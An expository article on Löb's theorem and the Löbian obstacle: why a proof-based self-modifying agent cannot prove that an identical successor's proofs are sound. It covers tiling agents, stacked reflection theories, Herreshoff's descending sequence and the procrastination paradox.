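# The Löbian Obstacle: Why an Agent That Relies on Proof Cannot Fully Trust an Identical Successor

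## Löb's theorem and what it means for a system to trust its own proofs

The Löbian obstacle is a limit on agents that act only on what they can prove. If such an agent reasons in a consistent system of axioms, it cannot in general prove that whatever an identical successor proves is true, so it lacks the most direct justification for building that successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out this result in 2013 for artificial agents that redesign themselves. The mathematics comes from Martin Löb, a logician at the University of Leeds. *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb, 1955) answered a question about one self-referential sentence of arithmetic and proved a theorem that covers any system able to describe its own proofs.

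### Proofs as checkable objects

A formal system, or theory, is a set of axioms together with rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that there must be a mechanical method for deciding whether a given formula is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A machine can therefore check a proof, even one that took centuries to find.

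The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its axioms govern zero, the operation of adding one, addition and multiplication. It also has an induction axiom for every property its language can express: if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but a mechanical procedure can check whether a given formula is one of them. Below, T is PA or any formal system that extends it, and "T proves φ", written T ⊢ φ, means that the formula φ has a proof in T.

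A theory T is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A sound theory is consistent, since contradictions are not true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. Goodstein's theorem, which provides an example, states that certain sequences of whole numbers all eventually reach 0, though they may grow enormous first. Reuben Goodstein proved this in 1944 with methods that go beyond PA, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove it. Adding the axiom "some Goodstein sequence never reaches 0" to PA gives a consistent theory, because deriving a contradiction from that axiom would amount to proving Goodstein's theorem in PA. But the theory is unsound because the axiom is false, so someone who relied on it would believe a falsehood without ever running into a contradiction.

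### How arithmetic describes its own proofs

PA's formulas are about numbers, but Kurt Gödel found a way to use them to describe proofs, which are lists of symbols. He assigned a code number to every formula and every proof. "The number p codes a proof of the formula with code x" is then a relation between two numbers, and like divisibility, it can be checked by calculation for any given p and x. The statement that a proof of φ exists becomes "there is a number p that codes a proof of φ", which logicians abbreviate to □φ.

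T ⊢ φ and □φ are different kinds of thing. The first is a fact about T, stated from outside. The second is a formula in T's own language, which T may or may not prove. Three principles, the derivability conditions, connect them. In the form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* they are:

- D1: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. When a proof exists, T proves that one exists. Take the actual proof, work out its code number, and verify by calculation that the number codes a proof of φ.
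- D2: T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of "if φ then ψ" and a proof of φ, putting them end to end gives a proof of ψ, and T proves that this works.
- D3: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. This is D1 carried out inside T: if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable.

Löb listed five conditions, four of them from a 1939 textbook by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays, but the proof of the theorem directly uses only these three. None of them allows a step from □φ to φ. Such a step would seem harmless, since a proof is supposed to establish that its conclusion holds.

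### The theorem and its proof

Gödel proved his incompleteness theorem using a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, meaning that T proves H ↔ □H. Is H provable, or can T neither prove nor refute it? Nothing in H seems to settle the question, just as nothing in "this sentence is true" settles whether it is true.

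Löb showed that H is provable. The first version of the paper dealt with Henkin's sentence alone, and an anonymous referee suggested the general statement that now carries Löb's name. The referee was Henkin. The statement is this:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

Henkin's question falls out at once, because T proves □H → H by the way H was built.

The proof also needs the diagonal lemma. For any property that the language of T can express, the lemma constructs a sentence that T proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. The proof needs only this equivalence, though people often describe such sentences as "talking about themselves". Let L be the sentence the lemma constructs for the property "if this is provable, then φ", and suppose that T ⊢ □φ → φ. Each formula below is then a theorem of T.

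1. L ↔ (□L → φ). This is what the diagonal lemma provides.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)). The left-to-right half of line 1 is a theorem, so by D1 its provability is a theorem as well.
3. □L → □(□L → φ). By D2, a proof of L would yield a proof of "if L is provable, then φ".
4. □L → (□□L → □φ). D2 again, applied to the inner implication. Given a proof of L, and a proof that L is provable, there would be a proof of φ.
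5. □L → □□L. This is D3, and it provides the second ingredient that line 4 asks for.
6. □L → □φ. Lines 4 and 5 together: if L is provable, so is φ.
7. □L → φ. The assumption □φ → φ turns "φ is provable" into φ.
8. L. Line 7 is the right-hand side of the equivalence in line 1, so the left-hand side follows.
9. □L. By D1, since line 8 is a theorem.
10. φ. Lines 7 and 9.

The proof uses the assumption only at line 7. The earlier lines hold for every φ, including false ones. The same ten lines therefore show that T proves any φ for which it proves □φ → φ.

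At the referee's suggestion, Löb added a version in ordinary language. Let A be any sentence, and let B be "If this sentence is true, then so is A." If B is true, then A is true. But that is what B states, so B is true, and therefore A is true. This argument would prove any sentence, which is a paradox. The step corresponding to line 7 needs no extra assumption here, because "if A is true, then A" is trivial. When "true" is replaced by "provable in T", that step does need an extra assumption, and the result is a theorem about when T can prove it.

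Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where φ is a refutable statement such as 0 = 1, written ⊥. The formula ¬□⊥ means that T is consistent. It is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, because negating a statement is equivalent to saying that it implies ⊥. If T proved □⊥ → ⊥, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥, so a consistent T does not prove its own consistency.

These results extend well beyond PA. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) proved both incompleteness theorems in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. They first proved them for an abstract □ that satisfies derivability conditions, then showed that actual arithmetical provability is an instance. Their version of the second theorem applies to a theory with much less induction than PA, and to every consistent extension of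 it whose axioms a machine can recognise. They also mechanised a 1976 theorem of Robert Solovay about the laws that can be written using only "and", "or", "not", "if" and □. Solovay showed that the laws of this kind that PA proves in every instance are exactly the theorems of a modal logic called GL, whose characteristic axiom is Löb's theorem in internal form: □(□φ → φ) → □φ. A mechanical procedure decides what GL proves. So no undiscovered law of this kind could supply the step that PA is missing.

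### A given proof and every possible proof

T can still use its own proofs. For any particular number p and any sentence φ, T proves "if p codes a proof of φ, then φ". Calculation settles whether p codes a proof of φ. If it does, T proves φ by that very proof, and the conditional follows. If it does not, T proves that it does not, and the conditional follows because its first half is false.

PA proves that the number 1,000 does not code a proof of 2 + 2 = 5, and it proves the same about every other specific number. But it does not prove that no number codes such a proof. In *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, lecture notes on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Patrick LaVictoire rewrites this unproved statement in the form that Löb's theorem needs: "if 2 + 2 = 5 were provable, then 2 + 2 = 5". By Löb's theorem, PA could prove this only if it also proved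 2 + 2 = 5.

PA proves "if 2 + 2 = 4 is provable in PA, then 2 + 2 = 4", but only trivially, because it already proves 2 + 2 = 4. The problem affects some true statements as well as false ones. Goodstein's theorem is true but not provable in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA does not prove "if Goodstein's theorem is provable in PA, then it holds" either.

For each particular number, such as 1,000 or 1,001, PA can prove that the number does not code a proof of 0 = 1, but it cannot prove the general statement that no number does. This is because PA's axioms hold not only of the ordinary numbers but also of structures with additional, infinitely large elements after all the ordinary ones. In some of these structures, one of the extra elements satisfies the formula "codes a proof of 0 = 1", although it corresponds to no actual proof, since actual proofs are finite. The general statement is false in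 such a structure, so it cannot be a theorem of PA, because a theorem has to hold in every structure that satisfies the axioms.

Artemov (2026) thinks the usual moral is wrong for this reason. *Provability of Consistency* argues that Hilbert's original notion of consistency concerned real, finite proofs, and that the formula ¬□⊥ illegitimately brings in the infinite elements. Artemov replaces the formula with a "selector proof", which consists of a computable function that takes any number n and outputs a PA-proof that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1, and a single PA-proof that the function always succeeds. On this reading PA proves its own consistency, and Artemov claims that this result removes "perceived logical barriers" to self-verifying AI.

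The mathematics does not conflict with Löb's theorem, and Artemov calls Gödel's second theorem flawless. The disagreement is over what should count as "consistency". A selector proof establishes in PA that, for every n, "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" is provable. PA lacks the step of dropping "is provable" to conclude that, for every n, n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. An agent can manage without this general statement if it inspects each of its successor's proofs as it arrives, but not if it must approve the successor before those proofs are written. Selector proofs are also so easy to obtain that anyone who wants to base trust on them should be concerned. According to *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025), PA can establish consistency in this sense for infinitely many sound theories stronger than itself. PA does not thereby prove the extra theorems of those theories, or that those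 theorems are true.

### Trust as a theorem about another reasoner

Here, a theory T trusts a theory S if T proves □ₛφ → φ for every formula φ, where □ₛφ means that S has a proof of φ. Together these conditionals form the soundness schema for S, also called a reflection principle. The schema needs a separate conditional for each φ because Alfred Tarski proved that no formula in the language of a consistent arithmetical theory defines truth for that language. T therefore cannot express "everything S proves is true" in a single sentence.

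If a theory T trusts itself, then it proves □φ → φ for every sentence φ. By Löb's theorem, T then proves every φ, including contradictions, so only inconsistent theories trust themselves.

*Löb's theorem*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, describes the missing conditionals as sentences that "would increase massively our confidence" in PA. That seems doubtful. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own soundness, so a theory's proof that it is sound should not make an outsider trust it more. The conditionals matter because an agent that may act only on theorems cannot rely on its successor until it has proved that the successor is reliable.

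Restricting the schema to a narrow class of statements, such as "this action is safe", does not help much, because Löb's theorem applies to each φ separately. T proves the instance for this statement only if T already proves that the action is safe, in which case the agent does not need the successor's proof. Limiting the length of proofs does not avoid the problem either. LaVictoire points out in the discussion of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* that a version of the theorem holds for searches over proofs of bounded length.

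A cleverer attempt changes the definition of provability. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser proposed counting a proof of φ only if no proof with a smaller code refutes φ. For a consistent theory, this leaves the set of provable sentences unchanged, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory proves its own "consistency" when Rosser's formula replaces the standard one. The theory still cannot prove the soundness schema, and D1 alone is enough to show this. Let P be any provability formula that satisfies D1, and let D be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "not P(D)". Suppose T proved "if P(D), then D". Then T would prove that P(D) implies its own negation, so it would prove "not P(D)", and therefore D. By D1 it would also prove P(D), so T would be inconsistent.

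People who use PA seldom find this restrictive, because someone who accepts PA's axioms will usually accept, if asked, that whatever follows from them is true. Philosophers call this an implicit commitment, and *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) gives conditions under which accepting a theory commits one at least to every instance of a slightly stronger form of its soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, that commitment goes beyond the theory itself, so the person has moved, probably without noticing, to a stronger theory.

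Adding the soundness schema for T to T gives a theory, T⁺, that trusts T by construction. Ordinary set theory trusts PA without any added axioms, because it can define truth for arithmetic and prove that PA's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth. But T⁺ also satisfies the derivability conditions, so if it is consistent, it does not trust itself, and trusting T⁺ requires a stronger theory.

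The extra strength is unavoidable. Suppose T trusts S and both contain PA. Whenever S proves φ, T proves □ₛφ and, because it trusts S, also proves φ. T therefore proves everything that S proves. If S also proved everything that T proves, S would prove its own soundness schema and be inconsistent, which would make T inconsistent too. So a consistent theory can trust only strictly weaker theories, and no two consistent theories can trust each other.

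## A parent that must prove its successor safe

An agent that rewrites its own code must decide whether to trust the version that will replace it, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to that trust if both versions reason in the same theory. Yudkowsky raised this problem in a talk at the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The forum post *AI reflection problem*, which discusses the talk, describes the aim as an AI that can prove things about its own proofs and modify itself on that basis, without losing any of its ability to modify itself again.

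In 2012 Benja Fallenstein, later a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tried a general trick on a toy version of the problem in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. A reader found a flaw in the proof, and Fallenstein posted a second attempt the next day. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff refined their own results with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013. They released an early draft of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* by June 2013 and a later version in October.

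In his announcement of the draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky argues for proof because small risks accumulate over repeated rewrites. If each rewrite carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a thousand rewrites is about 63%. Testing a new version on sample problems leaves some risk every time. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, and if the axioms are true, a thousand proofs from them are no riskier than one. Yudkowsky limits the argument to changes that could be catastrophic, such as changes to the code that represents the AI's goals, and to the inside of a computer chip, where events are predictable enough for proofs to apply.

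### The two rules

The model has a parent, A₁, and a successor, A₀. (The subscripts decrease because the agents' strength will too.) Both agents reason in a theory T. Their world is deterministic and they have a complete description of it, so the model includes no sensors or probabilities. They share a goal G, which any outcome either satisfies or doesn't.

Let do(b) mean that the successor performs action b. The successor performs b only if it has found a proof in T that do(b) → G. It may never find such a proof, in which case it does nothing, so the parent cannot reasonably demand a guarantee of G. The parent therefore builds the successor only if it can prove in T that the result will be either G or ∅, a harmless default in which nothing important changes.

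The parent would like to reason as follows:

1. For every action b, do(b) → □(do(b) → G). The successor's code lets it act only on a proof.
2. For every action b, □(do(b) → G) → (do(b) → G). If there is a proof that b achieves the goal, then b achieves it.
3. For every action b, do(b) → G. This follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. If the successor performs no action, the result is ∅.
5. So the result of building the successor is G or ∅.

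Lines 1 and 4 are facts about a program and its surroundings, which the parent can prove by examining both. Line 2, the step from "the successor proved it" to "it is true", is an instance of the soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, T proves line 2 only if T already proves line 3 without it. The parent would therefore first need a proof that every action open to the successor, however poorly chosen, achieves the goal.

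*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a cleaner version of the derivation that allows for uncertainty about the world. Its agent has a fallback action for each possible observation, such as doing nothing, and departs from the fallback only if it has a proof that some other action has at least as high an expected utility. To approve a successor of the same design, the parent needs to prove just one formula from the soundness schema: for every observation and action, if T proves that the action is at least as good as the fallback, then it is. By Löb's theorem, if T proved this formula, T would also prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback after every observation, which would make the fallback "the worst of all possible policies". For example, an agent whose fallback is to do nothing would have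 a proof that wrecking the world is at least as good.

The parent could try to prove only that the successor is no less reliable than itself, but it would still need an extra assumption to act on that proof. Commenters on *AI reflection problem* recall that Wei Dai had suggested something similar on a mailing list about seven years before, with the parent proving that the successor proves exactly the same theorems. This is trivial when both use T. But it gives the parent only a conditional, "if my own theory is sound, the successor's conclusions are true", and to act on it the parent must assume that T is sound. Its rule is then to do whatever T proves on that assumption. A successor that followed the same rule would also act on theorems that depend on the extra assumption, and the parent would need a further assumption to vouch for those. One commenter objected that such an agent could copy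 its theorem prover, but not the decision rule that permitted the copying.

### Two numbers and a thousand dollars

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrate the model with two registers that can hold numbers. If the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12, the payoff is $20. Leaving the registers alone pays $0, and writing any other pair costs $1,000. So G is the $20 outcome, and ∅ is the $0 outcome.

The answer is 2 and 6, but suppose that the parent has not worked this out and wants to build a successor that will. The successor will write a pair only if it has a proof in PA that the pair has the right sum and product. The parent can prove that 3 × 5 is 15 and not 12, but it cannot prove that the successor will never find a proof in PA that 3 × 5 = 12. If PA were inconsistent, such a proof would exist, because an inconsistent theory proves everything. Conversely, a PA-proof that certified any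 wrong pair would make PA inconsistent, because PA also refutes the claim by calculation. "No proof in PA certifies a wrong pair" is therefore equivalent to the consistency of PA, which PA does not prove, so the parent cannot rule out the loss of $1,000.

In an example this small, the parent has other options. It can solve the equations itself, or run the successor's whole search in advance and check the output. It can also build a successor that multiplies instead of searching for proofs. PA proves that long multiplication gives the right product, so the parent can approve a successor that writes a pair only after multiplying it out.

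A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* asked why a calculator does not run into the Löbian obstacle, and the registers suggest an answer. The parent knows in advance what kind of claim the calculator will have to settle, and a fixed procedure settles it. An agent that must handle tasks not known in advance cannot rely only on a fixed set of procedures. It has to accept general arguments as they arise, and for a proof-based agent, that means accepting whatever T proves.

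### A chain that runs out

A parent with a stronger theory than its successor can complete the argument. Let T+1 be T⁺, which extends T with a soundness schema for T, but with that schema slightly strengthened to cover all numbers at once: "for every n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)". This schema gives the parent line 2 when its successor uses T. T+2 adds the same schema for T+1, T+3 adds it for T+2, and so on.

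An agent that uses PA+3 can build one that uses PA+2, which can build one that uses PA+1, which can build one that uses plain PA. This last agent has no added layers of trust left. It can still trust the fragments of PA that contain only finitely many induction axioms, so it could build a weaker successor, but this hardly helps. Fallenstein and Soares do the same count with layers added to ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. An agent that starts with seven layers can justify only seven rewrites.

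The added axioms are not especially doubtful. Fallenstein and Soares note that ZFC with any finite number of added layers is consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that the sets below it satisfy ZFC. Most people who rely on ZFC would probably be willing to add seven layers to it, but each rewrite uses up one layer.

The number of rewrites is still finite if the parent starts with T+ω, the theory that contains all the axioms of T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on. This parent can trust a successor that uses T+n for any finite n, but not one that uses T+ω itself. It therefore has to choose a particular T+n for its successor, such as T+1,000,000. The successor then has a million rewrites left, and its own successor has fewer.

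Starting with a theory stronger than T+ω only delays the choice of a finite number. T+ω+1 adds the soundness schema for T+ω, so a parent that uses it can build a successor with T+ω, which must then pick a finite number for its own successor. Expressions such as ω, ω+1 and ω+ω stand for ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. If you start at any ordinal and keep moving to a smaller one, you reach zero after finitely many moves. Every chain of this kind is therefore finite, though a parent at T+ω can make it as long as it chooses.

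Later agents in the chain can also prove less mathematics. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written in powers of 2, exponents included, so that 4 becomes 2². Changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1 gives 3³ − 1 = 26. Writing 26 in powers of 3, changing every 3 to a 4 and subtracting 1 gives 41, and the sequence continues in the same way. The sequence that starts from 3 reaches 0 in five steps. The one that starts from 4 also reaches 0, but the number of steps has more than 121 million digits.

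For each individual starting number, PA proves that the sequence reaches 0. PA also proves that it has such a proof for every starting number. PA+1 adds the step from "provable for every n" to "true for every n", so it proves Goodstein's theorem. Suppose an agent must decide whether to install a program that follows the Goodstein sequence from any number a user enters, and the program must not run forever. An agent that uses PA+1 can approve the program in advance, but its successor, which uses PA, can't approve it until the user enters a number. Each further step down loses theorems in the same way.

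Logicians can measure this loss using a theory's proof-theoretic ordinal, which indicates roughly how long and complicated an induction the theory can justify. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that for most theories this ordinal equals the theory's rank in a hierarchy of trust, where a theory ranks above those it proves sound for a certain class of statements. So an agent that has to step down this hierarchy each time it builds a successor gives up mathematical power as well as a formal permission.

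There are endless chains of other kinds. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) points out that there are infinite sequences of consistent, reasonable theories in which each proves the next one consistent, although it is hard, and may be impossible, to define one that contains only theories mathematicians would naturally use. Whether an endless sequence exists, and whether a computer can list it, depends on how much each theory can trust the next. A computer can list one in which each theory proves that the next is right about all statements of the form "some number passes this mechanical test". *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018) shows that a computer can no longer do so when the trust has to cover somewhat more complex statements, of the form "for some n, every m passes this test". If the trust has to cover statements about all sets of numbers, and the theories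 are in fact right about such statements, no endless sequence exists. An agent that needs to trust its successors only on simple matters therefore still has options, and Fallenstein's logical workaround makes use of this.

### Three reasonable principles

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff trace the obstacle to three reasonable principles. An agent that gives up any one of them can avoid the obstacle.

The Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is that a parent must be able to trust a successor without predicting its particular actions. The parent's argument above is consistent with this principle because it makes claims about every action b and none about which action the successor will choose. Without the principle, the obstacle disappears, because the parent can run the successor's search in advance, see that the successor will write 2 and 6, and check that pair. But the parent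 has then done the successor's thinking itself, and a parent that can approve only what it has already worked out cannot build anything cleverer than itself.

The tiling principle is that agents of a given design should be able to approve successors of the same design, generation after generation, as identical tiles cover a floor. A parent that ignores this principle can build a calculator or an agent with a weaker theory, which may be fine for a single job. But this is a very odd plan for self-improvement, because most changes to a program leave most of it unchanged. An agent that cannot justify running an exact copy of itself also cannot justify running that copy on a faster processor, at least not by the direct argument.

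The naturalistic principle is that an agent judges changes to itself by the same rule as any other action in the world. To see what it costs to keep, consider an agent with a more relaxed rule. It approves an action if the action is safe, or if T proves that the action is approvable by this very rule. Write ψ(b) for "b is approvable". Then, by definition:

ψ(b) ↔ (b is safe) or □ψ(b).

The definition makes the agent approve every b, safe or not. It is meant to let a parent accept a successor's approval without requiring the proof behind it to be correct. But T can prove □ψ(b) → ψ(b) directly from the definition, so by Löb's theorem T proves ψ(b) for every b. ψ(b) is in effect Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability, and the added safety condition has no effect.

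An agent that gives up the naturalistic principle can repair the rule by sorting its actions into external ones, which affect the world, and internal ones, which change the agent:

- It may perform an external action only if the action achieves G.
- It may perform an internal action only if the agent that results will act only on proofs that its actions satisfy this same pair of conditions.

To approve an internal change, the parent only has to show that the new agent will act on proofs, which is line 1 of the original argument. It can read this off the code, and it never needs line 2. This also avoids the relaxed rule's trap, because an external action needs a proof that it achieves the goal, and a proof that it is approvable does not count. If T is sound, no sequence of internal changes, however long, ends in a harmful external action.

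The split rule works as logic, but it assumes a line between agent and world that a real machine does not have. Plugging in a new processor, for example, could count as either internal or external. If the rule forbids some internal change, the agent might build a device outside itself that makes the change for it. The rule also allows the agent to keep modifying itself forever and never do anything else.

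One commenter on *AI reflection problem* proposed a design with a similar boundary. A fixed program, M, searches for proofs and replaces a second program, O, whenever it finds a better program. Only O acts on the world. M could find many improvements to O without running into Löb's theorem. But the commenter conceded that such programs treat themselves as if they were outside the universe, so O might destroy M's hardware while mining for materials. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, also considers a restricted arrangement, in which the second agent may think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its source code it can rewrite.

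### What a solution has to achieve

Judging by the repairs that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff reject and the ones they treat as progress, a satisfactory design has to meet four conditions:

1. The successor's theory is as strong as the parent's, and this remains so through any number of generations. Stacked layers of trust fail here.
2. The parent approves the successor on general grounds, without predicting its actions and without a special rule for changes to itself.
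3. Approval has a real connection with the goal. The relaxed rule fails this, since it approves everything.
4. The agent's axioms are ones that a sensible reasoner could believe. It is not enough for them to be consistent.

The last condition is easy to overlook. One of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's workarounds gives the agents a theory that proves set theory is inconsistent. That claim is almost certainly false, and they offer the workaround only as a technical advance.

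The third condition is harder to meet than it looks, because too much trust also does damage. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants a button pressed and does not mind when. It reasons that if it does nothing now, its next version will either press the button or have a sound argument for waiting, so the button will get pressed eventually. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed. The Löbian obstacle protects an agent that uses ZFC from this mistake. The agent cannot prove that its next version's reasoning is sound, so it cannot complete the argument for waiting, and it presses the button.

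### How far the result reaches

Löb's theorem prevents an agent that acts only on theorems of a consistent theory T from approving a successor on the specific ground that whatever the successor proves in T is true. More computing power does not help, because T contains no proof of that claim for the agent to find.

The successor may still be safe. If T is sound, a successor that acts only on T's theorems will behave as the parent hopes, and an outsider who accepts T's soundness can see this. The parent may also be able to approve a particular successor that uses T by some other argument, as it can with the registers. The result does not settle whether a different rule of action would allow trust to continue indefinitely.

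The result affects designs proposed before 2013. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a program that rewrites itself as soon as it finds a proof that rewriting is better than carrying on. Fallenstein and Soares argue that it cannot approve a rewrite into another Gödel machine that uses the same theory. They also find that it cannot prove any rewrite strictly better than carrying on, because it would first have to prove an upper limit on how well carrying on would turn out. The machine cannot prove its theory consistent, and in an inconsistent theory a later version might happen to find a "proof" in favour of the best possible policy and adopt it. The machine therefore cannot rule out that carrying on would lead to the best possible outcome.

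The obstacle can arise even without proof in the strict sense. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that Löb's theorem holds for any notion of belief that satisfies the three derivability conditions, provided that the agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy these conditions. The logics of knowledge add that whatever the agent knows is true, and by Löb's theorem this makes them inconsistent. A common logic of belief adds only that the agent does not believe a contradiction, but this also makes it inconsistent. The derivability conditions are demanding, because an agent that satisfies them believes every consequence of its beliefs and every theorem of its logic, which no person comes close to doing.

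Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not expect the obstacle to block AI. In the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky acknowledges that whoever builds a safe AI may solve the problem as a side effect. The case for working on it anyway is an analogy with chess. A method for perfect play with unlimited computing power is far from a program that wins games, but someone who could not describe even that method would be confused about chess itself. Similarly, someone who cannot say how an idealised agent would justify a trustworthy successor is unlikely to manage it for a real one.

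A critic in the same discussion objected that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, and that work on one of them would almost certainly turn out to be irrelevant. The critic said one could just as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own weights. Yudkowsky replied that a paper showing how one economy could build another while preserving its basic prices would be interesting too, and that a precise model is useful even when it is wrong, because people can say exactly where it fails.

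The critic's doubt about the odds is reasonable, and the chess comparison does not address it. Everyone agrees on the rules of chess, but nobody in 2013 knew whether self-improving systems would use anything like proofs. Fallenstein and Soares offer a better defence. They grant that formal logic is a poor tool for describing the physical world, but argue that it is a natural one for reasoning about source code, and that a system that needs very high confidence in some property of its next version will probably use it for that purpose.

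## Logical systems designed to trust their successors

Stacked theories start from PA and go up, so an agent that steps down one level at each rewrite soon reaches PA and has no lower level left for its next successor. Several researchers have looked for an endless sequence of agents in which each can trust the next. Most of their agents still act only on theorems, in theories to which Löb's theorem applies. The designs change what an agent has to prove about its successor, or how each agent's theory refers to its successor's.

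### A descent with no bottom

The simplest idea is to define the theories starting with the first agent's, T₀, so the numbers now increase with each successor. Let T₀ be PA together with the soundness schema for T₁, let T₁ be PA together with the soundness schema for T₂, and so on without end. An agent that uses T₀ could build one that uses T₁, which could build one that uses T₂, and so on, with no last agent.

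This definition is legitimate, although it looks circular because each theory depends on the next and there is no starting point. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that such definitions work. The method that lets a sentence refer to itself also lets infinitely many theories refer to one another. The proof also shows that the definition has only one solution, in the sense that any two solutions prove the same theorems.

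Unfortunately, that solution is useless, because the only line of theories that fits the definition is one in which every theory is inconsistent. Such a line fits because an inconsistent Tₙ₊₁ proves every φ, PA can verify that it does, and the soundness schema in Tₙ turns each "Tₙ₊₁ proves φ" into φ. Tₙ therefore proves every φ and is inconsistent too.

Gödel's second theorem gives a more direct proof. Let V be PA plus the axiom "at least one theory in the line is consistent", and reason in V:

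1. Pick a consistent theory from the line, Tₙ.
2. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, because the soundness schema covers 0 = 1.
3. So Tₙ proves V's extra axiom. It also contains PA, so it proves everything that V proves.
4. Since Tₙ is consistent, V is consistent too.

V has now proved its own consistency, so V is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes V's extra axiom, which means every theory in the line is inconsistent.

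V does not identify which theory is consistent, so line 2 needs a proof in PA that every Tₙ proves the next theory consistent. Here that is obvious from the definition. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* records a theorem of Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay about such sequences. A computer can list an endless sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next consistent. But if PA proves, in one general statement, that each theory does so, then the theories are not all consistent. In a working descent, therefore, PA can prove each step separately but not all of them in one statement.

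### Trust that depends on set theory

Herreshoff found such a descent by making each theory's trust conditional. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". Then Tₙ consists of PA and, for every formula φ, the axiom

ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ),

where □ₙ₊₁ stands for provability in Tₙ₊₁. (As with the stacked theories, the full version covers all numbers at once.) T₁₀₀₀ can check by calculation that 1,000 does not code a contradiction in ZFC, and it then has the whole soundness schema for T₁₀₀₁. If ZFC is consistent, the same check succeeds at every other number. PA cannot prove that it always succeeds, since that would amount to proving ZFC consistent, so the argument with V breaks down at line 2.

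*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* reports that Albert Visser had built almost the same sequence in 1988. The proof that its theories are consistent works in ZFC and starts by supposing that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest number n that codes a proof of a contradiction from ZFC. PA can check this, so the condition in Tₙ's extra axioms fails and Tₙ proves only what PA proves. Tₙ₋₁ is PA with one layer of trust, Tₙ₋₂ is PA with two, and T₀ is PA with n. ZFC proves that PA with any finite number of these layers is consistent. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", which is equivalent to "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".

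We can now argue from outside ZFC that if ZFC is consistent, so is T₀. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could verify this by calculation. ZFC would then prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory does. The later theories are also consistent, because each theory proves everything that the next one proves.

The repair has a serious drawback, because every theory in the line proves that ZFC is inconsistent. Suppose we add the statement C, "ZFC is consistent", to each theory. C implies ψ(n) for every n, so Tₙ + C proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound. A sound theory cannot refute C if C is true, so Tₙ + C also proves that Tₙ₊₁ + C is consistent. PA proves that this holds for every n, so the argument with V works again and every Tₙ + C is inconsistent. Tₙ alone therefore proves that C is false, which means it proves that ZFC is inconsistent.

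Each agent therefore proves that some number codes a contradiction in ZFC. The theory with that number is just PA, which gives no basis for trusting a successor, so the agent also proves that the line of trust will end. Yet for any particular number, it can prove that the line does not end there. If ZFC is consistent, the line never ends, and the agents are wrong to conclude that it will. They always keep the logical strength they need to build another successor, but no sensible reasoner could believe their axioms.

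### The procrastination paradox

False axioms can lead to bad decisions, as the button example showed. Fallenstein and Soares derived that example from an axiom that is too strong to be consistent, which lets an agent trust future versions that use the same system. The same problem occurs with Herreshoff's theories, even though they are consistent.

Suppose one agent acts at each of the times 0, 1, 2 and so on, and agent n uses Tₙ. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will. Unlike ZFC, Tₙ allows the step from "agent n + 1 has a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that a later agent will press the button" to "a later agent will press the button". Every agent can therefore complete the argument for waiting, so nobody ever presses the button.

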